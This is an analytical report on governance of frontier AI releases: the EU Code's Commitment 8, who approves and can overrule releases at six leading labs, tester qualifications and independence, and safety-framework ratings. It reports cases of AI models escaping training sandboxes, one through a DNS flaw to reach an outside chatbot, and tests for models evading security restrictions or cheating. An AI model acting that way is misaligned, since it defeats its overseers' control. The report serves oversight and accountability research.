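| New York, RAISE Act | The company describes its own governance | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| NIST framework | Documented roles; executives responsible for risk decisions | Assessors who were not front-line developers | Training | To be considered when managing risk | None |
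| GDPR, Articles 37–39 | Data protection officer | No instructions; no dismissal for doing the job; no conflict of interest | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | Those necessary for the work and for keeping up expertise | 2% of global turnover or €10 million |
| Digital Services Act, Article 41 | Compliance function and its head | Separate from operations; management body must approve removal of the head | Professional qualifications, knowledge and experience | Sufficient authority, stature and resources | 6% of global turnover |

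The largest difference is that Commitment 8 gives the monitoring executive no job security comparable to a data protection officer's, although it does separate that executive from research. The AI Act's drafters could have copied this protection from Article 38 of the GDPR, which was already several years old. A company that signs the Code can still add it to its own employment contracts.

### Do fixed roles suit an AI laboratory?

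Banks developed arrangements like those in Commitment 8 for businesses with fairly stable departments and long records of losses. An AI laboratory may turn a research project into a product within months, and then reorganise the research and product teams. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) raises the problem that very specific rules for AI go out of date. The Code's drafters asked for regular updates of the safety chapter, perhaps every two years, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

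Research and safety are also harder to separate than trading and risk management. Suppose one executive leads both the team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and the team that tests whether it does. Training the model is product development, so the Code's condition would exclude this executive from the monitoring role, even though they may understand the model's dangers best.

This objection is partly mistaken about the Code, which gives titles such as chief risk officer only as examples and lets a company reorganise as often as it likes if it updates its framework and records the change. Frequent reorganisation makes a written allocation of responsibilities more useful, because a task can easily be left with no one responsible for it when two teams merge. Data protection officers have also worked in fast-growing technology companies since 2018, so a protected role does not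 need the slow routines of a bank.

The objection applies more strongly to the presumption. A company's lawyers will usually prefer an arrangement the Code already accepts to a better one they would have to defend. AI companies may therefore end up with much the same four roles before anyone knows whether those roles reduce harm. Edelman's research on civil rights offices is a reason to worry about this, and the studies of banks only weakly support any particular reporting line.

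But the case for separating monitoring from research depends little on evidence from banks. An executive who has promised a model by May has a reason to interpret a doubtful test result favorably, and a laboratory that releases models more often will face that temptation more often. The executive who leads both training and testing could keep both teams and become the risk owner, while someone else repeats the most important tests and signs the risk assessment. That person would need enough technical skill to disagree with the executive, which Commitment 8 doesn't require.

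## Who approves releases at the leading AI companies, and who can overrule them?

The EU's Code, California and New York all let companies choose who approves releases. Of six leading developers, OpenAI is the clearest about who decides, naming its chief executive. Meta has written that "a leadership team" decides, and xAI has not named anyone.

Most of what the public knows about who approves releases comes from the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that lawmakers increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the elements they share. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*,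 Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies rewrite these documents often, and several did so in 2026, so each row describes the arrangement on the date shown and may since have changed.

| Company and date | Who writes the risk report | Who advises | Who approves | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff; no named author | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Board | Its safety committee can demand reports and review decisions |
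| Anthropic, rules in force until February 2026 | Testing staff | Internal reviewers, sometimes outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board, through its general powers | The decision, the report and the feedback, before release |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The company, in published risk reports | Outside reviewers in some cases | Management; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Board, through its general powers | At least the cases it has to approve |
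| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff; no named author | No one named | An "appropriate" internal council | No one named | No specific rule |
| Meta, February 2025 | Staff; no named author | Reviewers from several disciplines | "A leadership team" | No one named | No specific rule |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, with a recommendation | No separate body named | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No one named | General oversight, with internal audit |
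| xAI, August 2025 | No one named; risk owners manage each danger | No one named | No one named | No one named | No specific rule |

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI runs largely automated tests on every model its framework covers. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model looks dangerous enough to need special protection, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each one to a safeguard, and estimates the risk that remains.

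The framework doesn't specify who writes the reports. In August 2026 OpenAI told The Next Web that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). These leads probably write the reports or supervise the people who do.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as "a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders". The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and approve the release.

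The group depends on the person it advises, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who settles anything the members can't agree on. Leadership can choose not to reappoint a member it finds difficult. OpenAI didn't identify the members when it published the framework in April 2025, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of them were also responsible for launching products.

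Leadership can also decide without waiting for the group, and doesn't have to tell the board when it does. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot hold up a release by never finishing its review. It is reasonable to guard against this, because advisers with no deadline can block any release by asking for one more test. But the rule goes much further than necessary, since a ten-day deadline would have been enough and the framework already has a fast track for urgent cases.

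OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. If the chief executive overruled the group, many employees could find out, and that may restrain a chief executive more than anything else in the framework.

The group has the final say on two narrower questions. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, and a model outside the framework needs neither report. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if staff disagree, the group decides, according to 日本時事新聞. However, the group can't make OpenAI delay a release, even by a week, to prevent an incident.

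### What OpenAI's board committee can do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024, led by the chief executive, Sam Altman, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions (Fortune, 2024). It could hardly act as a check on Altman while he led it. In September 2024, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on OpenAI's board, became chair. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked about Altman's departure from the committee.

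OpenAI said at the time that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. In October 2025, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

The *Preparedness Framework* is six months older than that agreement and describes the committee's powers in weaker terms. The committee gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision "where necessary". The framework sets no notice period, whereas Pellworth's directors had five days. OpenAI's leadership could therefore launch a product before informing the committee, and reversing the decision would then mean recalling a product that people already use. OpenAI may well brief the committee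 earlier in practice, but when the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, he wouldn't say, because its proceedings are confidential.

It is also unclear which directors have the most say over releases in Europe. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes" to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, and refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for release decisions. The Irish directors could presumably keep a model off the European market while the parent launched it everywhere else, because their company is the one that legally provides the model in Europe. However, directors of a subsidiary rarely defy a parent that can replace them.

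Under the same document, OpenAI does not deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above the acceptable level. This rule may do little to limit the chief executive, who also decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A chief executive who wants to launch will not usually write down that the risk is unacceptable. The document is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53, so the state could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke the rule.

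### The stages OpenAI described in November 2026

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that cover a model's safeguards as well as the model itself.

According to 日本時事新聞, before staff can use a model outside OpenAI's sealed research environment, the company tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of real work from its coding tool to see how the model behaves. It also checks how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and publishes a system card reporting the results. The most capable models also go to outside testers.

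This is an improvement on Pellworth, where staff use needed nobody's approval. But a review needs someone who can fail the model, and OpenAI is less clear about who that is. The Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The older framework covers systems for internal use only if they substantially extend what AI can do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides on those. OpenAI has not made clear who approves a more ordinary model for staff use.

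### The GPT-4 test in India

Before OpenAI had any of these arrangements, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with its main investor, Microsoft. The board was supposed to review and approve powerful new models before either company released them.

In late 2022 Microsoft was testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which neither company had released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in June 2024 that he had been told Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

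Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and Microsoft at first denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After a further review, Shaw said that a small test had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand. OpenAI responded to Roose's article with a general statement that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems.

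Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mentioned the test to the directors during a six-hour board meeting. One director heard about it from an employee in the hallway on the way out. Hagey also reports that Altman once told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the evidence and found approval for only one.

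Microsoft later admitted that a test took place without prior review, but its admission does not establish who at OpenAI knew, or when. There is no sign that the test hurt anyone, but it is worth remembering because it happened so easily. The safety board could refuse its approval, but it apparently had no control over the computers, so a partner that already had the model could run it without asking. The engineers running the trial may also not have thought of it as a release, since it involved only a small share of one country's users.

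A year later, on 17 November 2023, the directors used their strongest remedy and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Toner, one of the three, later said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI's new board cited an outside law firm's review, which had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Either way, a board has much less power to overrule a chief executive if the staff and investors side with the chief executive.

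### The pause in August 2026

OpenAI's current procedures faced a difficult challenge in the summer of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July. Separately, early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the model it was preparing for release. It had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

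OpenAI had not said who ordered the two-week pause, The Next Web noted, and it has not said who ended it either. Under OpenAI's formal process, the Safety Advisory Group would have judged whether Astra had reached the threshold and advised the chief executive, who would have decided. That may be what happened, but OpenAI attributed the finding only to "preliminary evidence" and didn't name a group or a person.

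OpenAI had less choice under the framework than the announcement suggests. A model at the Critical level needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. If Astra was at that level and the safeguards weren't ready, continuing to train it would have broken the policy. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which the company had never given to a model before.

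In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI had announced the rewrite but was still rating models under the old text. Constantin reports that most of that text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted what the company was building.

Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system was not running on the model that escaped in July. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since replaced that judgement with a rule that makes monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol.

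### The pause in September 2026

On 20 September, a model working on a search task got out through a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as cited by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. It then took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

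OpenAI then paused training until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. The public did not hear about the pause for more than a week. Again, OpenAI has not named who ordered the pause or who allowed training to resume, though the restart was at least as important a decision. OpenAI had detected this incident quickly and still needed hours to act, so it matters who judged the new barriers good enough.

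The company responded with a central control system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would have saved little time on 20 September if people spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. The company also removed the need to find someone with enough authority to order a stop in one kind of emergency. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job now stops automatically and the system alerts security staff.

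During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior executives should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto it. The guidelines give the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as examples. The executives in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. OpenAI had begun to apply these ideas and expected to change them further.

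Giving more people a veto catches more mistakes but also blocks more harmless work. Suppose each of three executives has a 50% chance of objecting to a dangerous run and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, at least one will object to 88% of the dangerous runs (1 − 0.5³) and 27% of the safe ones (1 − 0.9³). Their judgments would not be fully independent, though, because all three would read the same safety case, and two of them work in research and presumably want the results.

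The guidelines cover training. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the head of safety has no such veto over a release.

### Anthropic's two approvers

Until February 2026, Anthropic's rules required joint approval for a release from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Testing staff wrote a report on what the model could do, and other staff criticised the report. On difficult questions, the two approvers could also ask outside experts. If they decided to go ahead, they had to send the board their decision, the report and the criticism before the release.

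On paper, the officer had far more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The officer was responsible for approving training and deployment decisions and for making sure that safety work had enough resources. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board about serious ones. Complaints about the officer could go to a director instead.

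The policy did not specify what happened if the two approvers disagreed. Since it called for a joint decision, either could presumably block a release, but the chief executive was the other approver's boss. In October 2024 the other approver's post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably say no to a chief executive more safely than Pellworth's head of safety could. Kaplan was also a senior leader of the research whose results he had to judge, a combination that the EU's Code is meant to keep out of its monitoring role.

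In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the policy's stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against the most sophisticated insiders. The board had to approve such changes, so the two approvers couldn't make this one alone. Still, the policy binds Anthropic only loosely if the company can change a requirement a week before it applies.

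### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the 2026 revision

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic created it to give people with no financial stake a say in how the company balances profit against its public mission. Until 2026 the trustees had a modest role in releases. They received the same papers as the board, and the board consulted them on changes to the policy. They could choose different directors if they disliked a decision, but that was a slow way to affect an imminent launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

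Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, gave the trustees a direct role in some decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board and the Trust must both approve the decision when the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to the danger that already exists. If a rival's product can already teach a novice to make a toxin, a second product with the same ability adds little marginal risk, even though the total danger is high. GovAI describes this approval as an additional commitment for special cases, so management still decides on ordinary releases.

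It is right to require higher approval in these cases, because "others are already doing it" is a convenient argument for someone who wants to launch. But in the same revision, Anthropic made that argument much more important by dropping its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It can now continue if the required people approve, and the trustees' new veto covers decisions that the old policy had mostly ruled out.

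Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new risk reports support that claim because they cover total risk, marginal risk and the company's reasons for continuing. Anthropic could therefore publicly call the industry's overall risk unacceptable and still proceed, but readers would at least know that management had understood the danger. Anthropic (2026) had updated the policy again by 26 May, so anyone relying on a particular approval rule needs to check its date.

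### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind assigns release decisions to committees. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* traces the company's process from early-warning tests through safeguards to a judgement on the remaining risk, with a safety case for models that reach a critical level. Under the February 2025 framework, such a model can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. Google gave three examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, but no rule for choosing among them. In September 2025, it extended the requirement to some large internal deployments.

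According to Google's published reports on its Gemini models, a team separate from the developers runs part of the safety evaluation to inform the release decision. The team tells the developers its broad findings but keeps its test questions secret so that they can't train the model to pass. This gives the councils better evidence than a developer's own tests would, but it doesn't show the public who sits on the councils or whether Google's chief executive can overrule them.

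At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. Staff send the officers test results from before and after the safeguards were added, along with a recommendation in which they must argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft also mentions internal audit and board oversight, but as part of its general corporate governance, and it describes no special procedure for a disputed model.

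At Meta, the "leadership team" can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Naming a team fails Rudzicz's check for a single name. xAI assigned owners to particular dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but not to the decision to release. A regulator could find out who decides at either company by asking, but customers have to guess.

### Should the chief executive have the last word?

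The companies give two main reasons for keeping discretion at the top. The first is that safety tests don't give clear answers. OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and somebody has to take responsibility for that judgment. The second is that committees tend to spread blame. If the chief executive decides, directors, courts and investigators know whom to hold to account, as long as the company is willing to say who made the decision.

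The other reason is competition. Kaplan told Time magazine in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. OpenAI has a similar clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not specifically require board approval for this.

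Critics reply that so much discretion leaves OpenAI committed to very little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk. That rule is hard to break when the chief executive appoints the advisers, may ignore their advice and also decides what "sufficiently" means.

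The critics have the stronger case on releases. Unclear test results mean that somebody has to use judgement, but they don't show that it should be the person with the most to gain from launching. Competition is a stronger argument, since a company that always waits may lose its influence to a less careful one. But directors or trustees can decide how much risk to accept for that reason as well as a chief executive can. They already do this under Anthropic's 2026 policy.

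Speed matters much more for stopping a model than for releasing one. Two and a half hours was a long time in September, when a model in training was reaching the outside world. Delaying a launch by a week costs money and sometimes holds back a product that would have helped people, such as a tool for repairing security flaws, but it is rarely an emergency. OpenAI could therefore let many people stop a model quickly and still require more than one person to approve its release. The simplest way would be to extend its own proposal for training runs to cover releases. The chief executive would still have to approve a release, but the head of safety could refuse, and the board committee would settle the dispute by a fixed date.

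## How can an outsider judge whether the reviewers are competent, well resourced and independent?

A veto for OpenAI's head of safety would do little good if the testers were unskilled or had only three days to test. Regulators, customers and investors can't watch the tests, so they have to rely on evidence that a company can document and somebody else can check.

### Who is qualified to test a model?

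Commitment 8 of the EU's Code sets no qualifications for the executive who monitors risk, but the Code does have a standard for the people who run the tests. In Appendix 3.4, Samwald and colleagues call for teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the particular risk. They list three signs of such expertise or knowledge:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
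- having designed a published method for evaluating the risk, if the method is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is too new for that, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a related one

The standard applies to the team as a whole, so a virologist who can't program and an engineer who knows no biology could meet it together.

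EU law is more specific about a comparable job at medical device companies. Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose duties include making sure that the company checks its devices properly before release. This person needs either a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant scientific field plus a year of experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices, or four years of such experience without the degree. The manufacturer must give the person's name to the authorities and may not put that person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly.

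An inspector can check the device rule with a diploma and an employment record, but a lawyer with one year in regulatory affairs would pass even without knowing how a pacemaker fails. The Code calls for knowledge of the danger itself, which a tester needs. However, its standard is vaguer, because the three signs are only indicative and "equivalent" experience could cover almost anyone.

Credentials are also weaker evidence of competence in a young field. Four of Pellworth's six testers have doctorates in machine learning. The tester who found the trick that got past the safeguards in May has no degree, but spent four years breaking into clients' networks to find their weak points. That tester qualifies under the Code, though a company that hired only people with doctorates would have rejected them. Credentials can go out of date too. Someone who designed a well-known hacking test in 2023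 can still cite it as a credential, even if current models solve every problem in it.

Testers' past findings are a better sign of their skill than their CVs. A company can measure this skill by hiding a flaw in a model and asking people to look for it. Anthropic's researchers did so in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams that did not know what the goal was. Three teams found it. Pellworth could hide ten weaknesses a year and publish how many its testers found, so that customers could judge the testers' skill. The score would not measure their ability to find weaknesses that nobody at Pellworth had thought to plant.

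### Staff, computing power and access

Companies rarely disclose how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked the nine AI companies graded in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) how many technical staff their safety research teams had. Five returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes.

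Headcount would be a rough guide anyway. A team of 50 that reviews a release every week can spend 250 person-days on each one, while Pellworth's six testers, with two releases a year, can spend more than 600. Person-days per release would be a fairer figure to ask for, and a company that tracks its staff's time could easily produce it.

Under Appendix 3.4, testers should also have enough computing power for long runs, simultaneous runs and repeats. If a model needs eight hours to break into a network and the computing budget limits every run to one hour, the model will look harmless. A promise of computing power, like the one OpenAI made to a safety team in 2023, is useful evidence only if outsiders can find out how much the team received.

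Access to the model affects results just as much. In Anthropic's experiment, the three successful teams could examine the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages. According to the Code, testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal activity and written reasoning. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had used a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and could see its reasoning if they needed to. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. Neither company reported giving outsiders direct access to the model's internals. Anyone with that much access could also leak or steal the model, which the Code recognises as a reason for caution.

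### How long is long enough?

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and testing methods. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, fixing errors in them, running them and analysing the results. Pellworth's capability tests took 15 business days.

The time testers get varies widely. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training and before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

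In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", although "more than three" was also an option. Even the testers with the longest access at these companies therefore seem to have had at least a week less than the Code suggests.

These figures measure different things. Unlike an outside tester's two weeks, the six months of safety work at OpenAI included repairs. Testers also need less time when they can reuse last year's tests. But less than a week seems too short for a new kind of risk, because testers would also have to find the mistakes in their own tests in that time.

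The dates of the testing matter as well as the number of days it lasted. OpenAI said its outside tests finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely. Google DeepMind said it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model's summary document did not mention them. Small changes are probably harmless in most cases, but an outsider should ask which version the testers had.

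### What do people still read?

AI systems now do much of the testing and checking. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that an AI model reviews the full record of what its internal coding assistants do and alerts staff to anything suspicious. Companies could hardly manage without such help, since one round of tests can produce more text than a team could read in a year. Relying on AI in this way changes what an outsider needs to know about the human reviewers.

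Suppose a round of tests at Pellworth produces 50,000 transcripts. An AI grader flags 300 as dangerous, and the testers read all 300. If the grader has missed another 50, nobody will see them unless the testers also read some of the unflagged transcripts. Reading 200 of those at random would give them only an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 50. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 2,900, which would take all six testers a week at five minutes per transcript. That is feasible, but a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

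Inspecting results also catches faults in the tests. Under the Code, teams should have engineering support to check results for software bugs and refusals, which can make a model look less capable than it is. A summary doesn't show whether a model scored zero because its tools crashed or because it can't do the task.

An outsider can ask how many transcripts people read, how they chose them, and which model did the grading. If the grader was an earlier version of the model under test, it may have the same blind spots.

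### Signs of independence

An organisation chart shows whom a reviewer reports to, but even with a good reporting line, the terms of employment can compromise the reviewer's independence. The formula for a head of safety's bonus is more informative than the amount. If half the bonus depends on sales, the head of safety loses money by delaying a launch, even if the board sets the pay. Outsiders should also ask who can dismiss the head of safety and whether the dismissal needs anyone else's consent. An AI company's head of safety usually has only the protection written into their contract, whereas EU law protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job.

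An outsider can also ask for records of objections. A useful record contains the objection in the reviewer's own words, the reply, the name of whoever made the decision and anything that changed as a result. Minutes with only "the group discussed the risk report and approved the release" don't show whether everyone agreed or the head of safety objected strongly.

An outsider can also ask whether the reviewers have ever stopped or delayed a release. A record with no objections is ambiguous, but less so as releases accumulate. Suppose that independent reviewers would object to one release in five, that reviewers controlled by their boss would never object, and that an outsider initially considers the two equally likely. After three releases without an objection, the chance that the reviewers are independent falls to 34%, and after ten to about 10%. The one in five is a guess, and it would be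 lower at a company whose engineers fix problems early. At two releases a year, Pellworth would take five years to reach ten.

A delay is good evidence of reviewers' power only if outsiders know who caused it. OpenAI has not said who ordered its two pauses in 2026, so although they show that the company can stop, outsiders can't tell whether its safety staff can force it to.

Testers from outside the company don't report to anyone there, and Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires them in addition to the company's own. A company is exempt if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The search could, for example, be a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the 20 days for testing. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

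Outside testers can still depend on the company for money and access. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays outside testers but never makes payment conditional on a particular conclusion. OpenAI named only three organisations with no financial ties to it: METR and the testing institutes of the British and American governments. It gives all its testers free use of its models but doesn't consider this a financial incentive.

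Both companies have the final say on what their own reports contain about outsiders' findings. OpenAI's outside testers also need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. METR published its results and said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions. That is reassuring about one report, but testers who hope for access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism.

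A company that keeps the questions from outsiders' tests could also train its model to do well on them. Google DeepMind said it does not log the questions, and OpenAI said it can avoid keeping them on request when technically possible.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve companies

Few outsiders have the time to collect all this, so many will turn to published ratings. The most detailed are in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

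The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. One is governance, which covers who decides, who challenges the decision, who audits, what the board does, and how open the company is about all this. The median governance score was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% (Cohere) to 49% (Anthropic). Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best performer on each criterion would score 75%.

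| Governance criterion | Typical result | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Median of 0% | Anthropic, 75% |
| Risk committee of senior managers | Median of 0% | G42, 90% |
| Internal audit | Seven companies at 0% | Microsoft, 50% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | Seven companies at 10% or less | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% |
| Board risk committee | Nine companies at 10% or less | OpenAI and Naver, 90% |

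The gap between 20% and 75% was the widest of the four groups. For analysing and evaluating risk, the median was 17% and the best combination only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from banks and airlines, whereas some methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a low governance score is harder to excuse than a low score for risk analysis, because companies can already take steps such as appointing a risk officer.

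On one criterion outside the governance group, every company scored 0%. None had promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

### What the scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues scored only what each company promised in its framework, so a 0% for internal audit means that the framework did not mention it. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all scored 0%, though companies of their size almost certainly have internal auditors.

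The scores can also overrate a company, because companies can break their promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on the model, although it had committed in its framework to share test results. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company could score well on outside audit by hiring auditors who know nothing about AI.

The scoring involved judgement too. One researcher gave the first governance scores, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. It is hard to separate "partially addressed" (25%) from "moderately addressed" (50%), and a one-step difference on a heavily weighted criterion can change a company's rank. Readers can check the reasoning, since the researchers published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores. They also disclosed that SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati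 company that came second on governance with 38%. That help gave G42 an advantage, though its score may still be right.

Finally, the scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 49% is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 has sections on how Anthropic chooses outside reviewers and on when and how they get access.

### Where the 2026 ratings disagree

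In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades based on evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts used public documents and the survey to grade companies on topics including privacy, military use and safety research. No company got more than a C+ overall. The table compares the five companies that SaferAI also scored.

| Company | SaferAI, governance | SaferAI, overall | Institute, governance | Institute, safety frameworks | Institute, overall |
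|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% | B | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% | C | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | D | F |
| Meta | 15% | 21% | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% | C− | C | C |

SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second on governance, but they rank the other three companies in opposite orders. Much of the difference comes from how they define governance. SaferAI looked for risk officers, committees and audits. Three of the institute's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mission. The institute's grade for safety frameworks is more relevant to release decisions than its governance grade.

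The wording of a single document also had a large effect on the scores SaferAI gave. Google DeepMind lost points when a new version of its framework replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI scored 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers. The institute's experts, however, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

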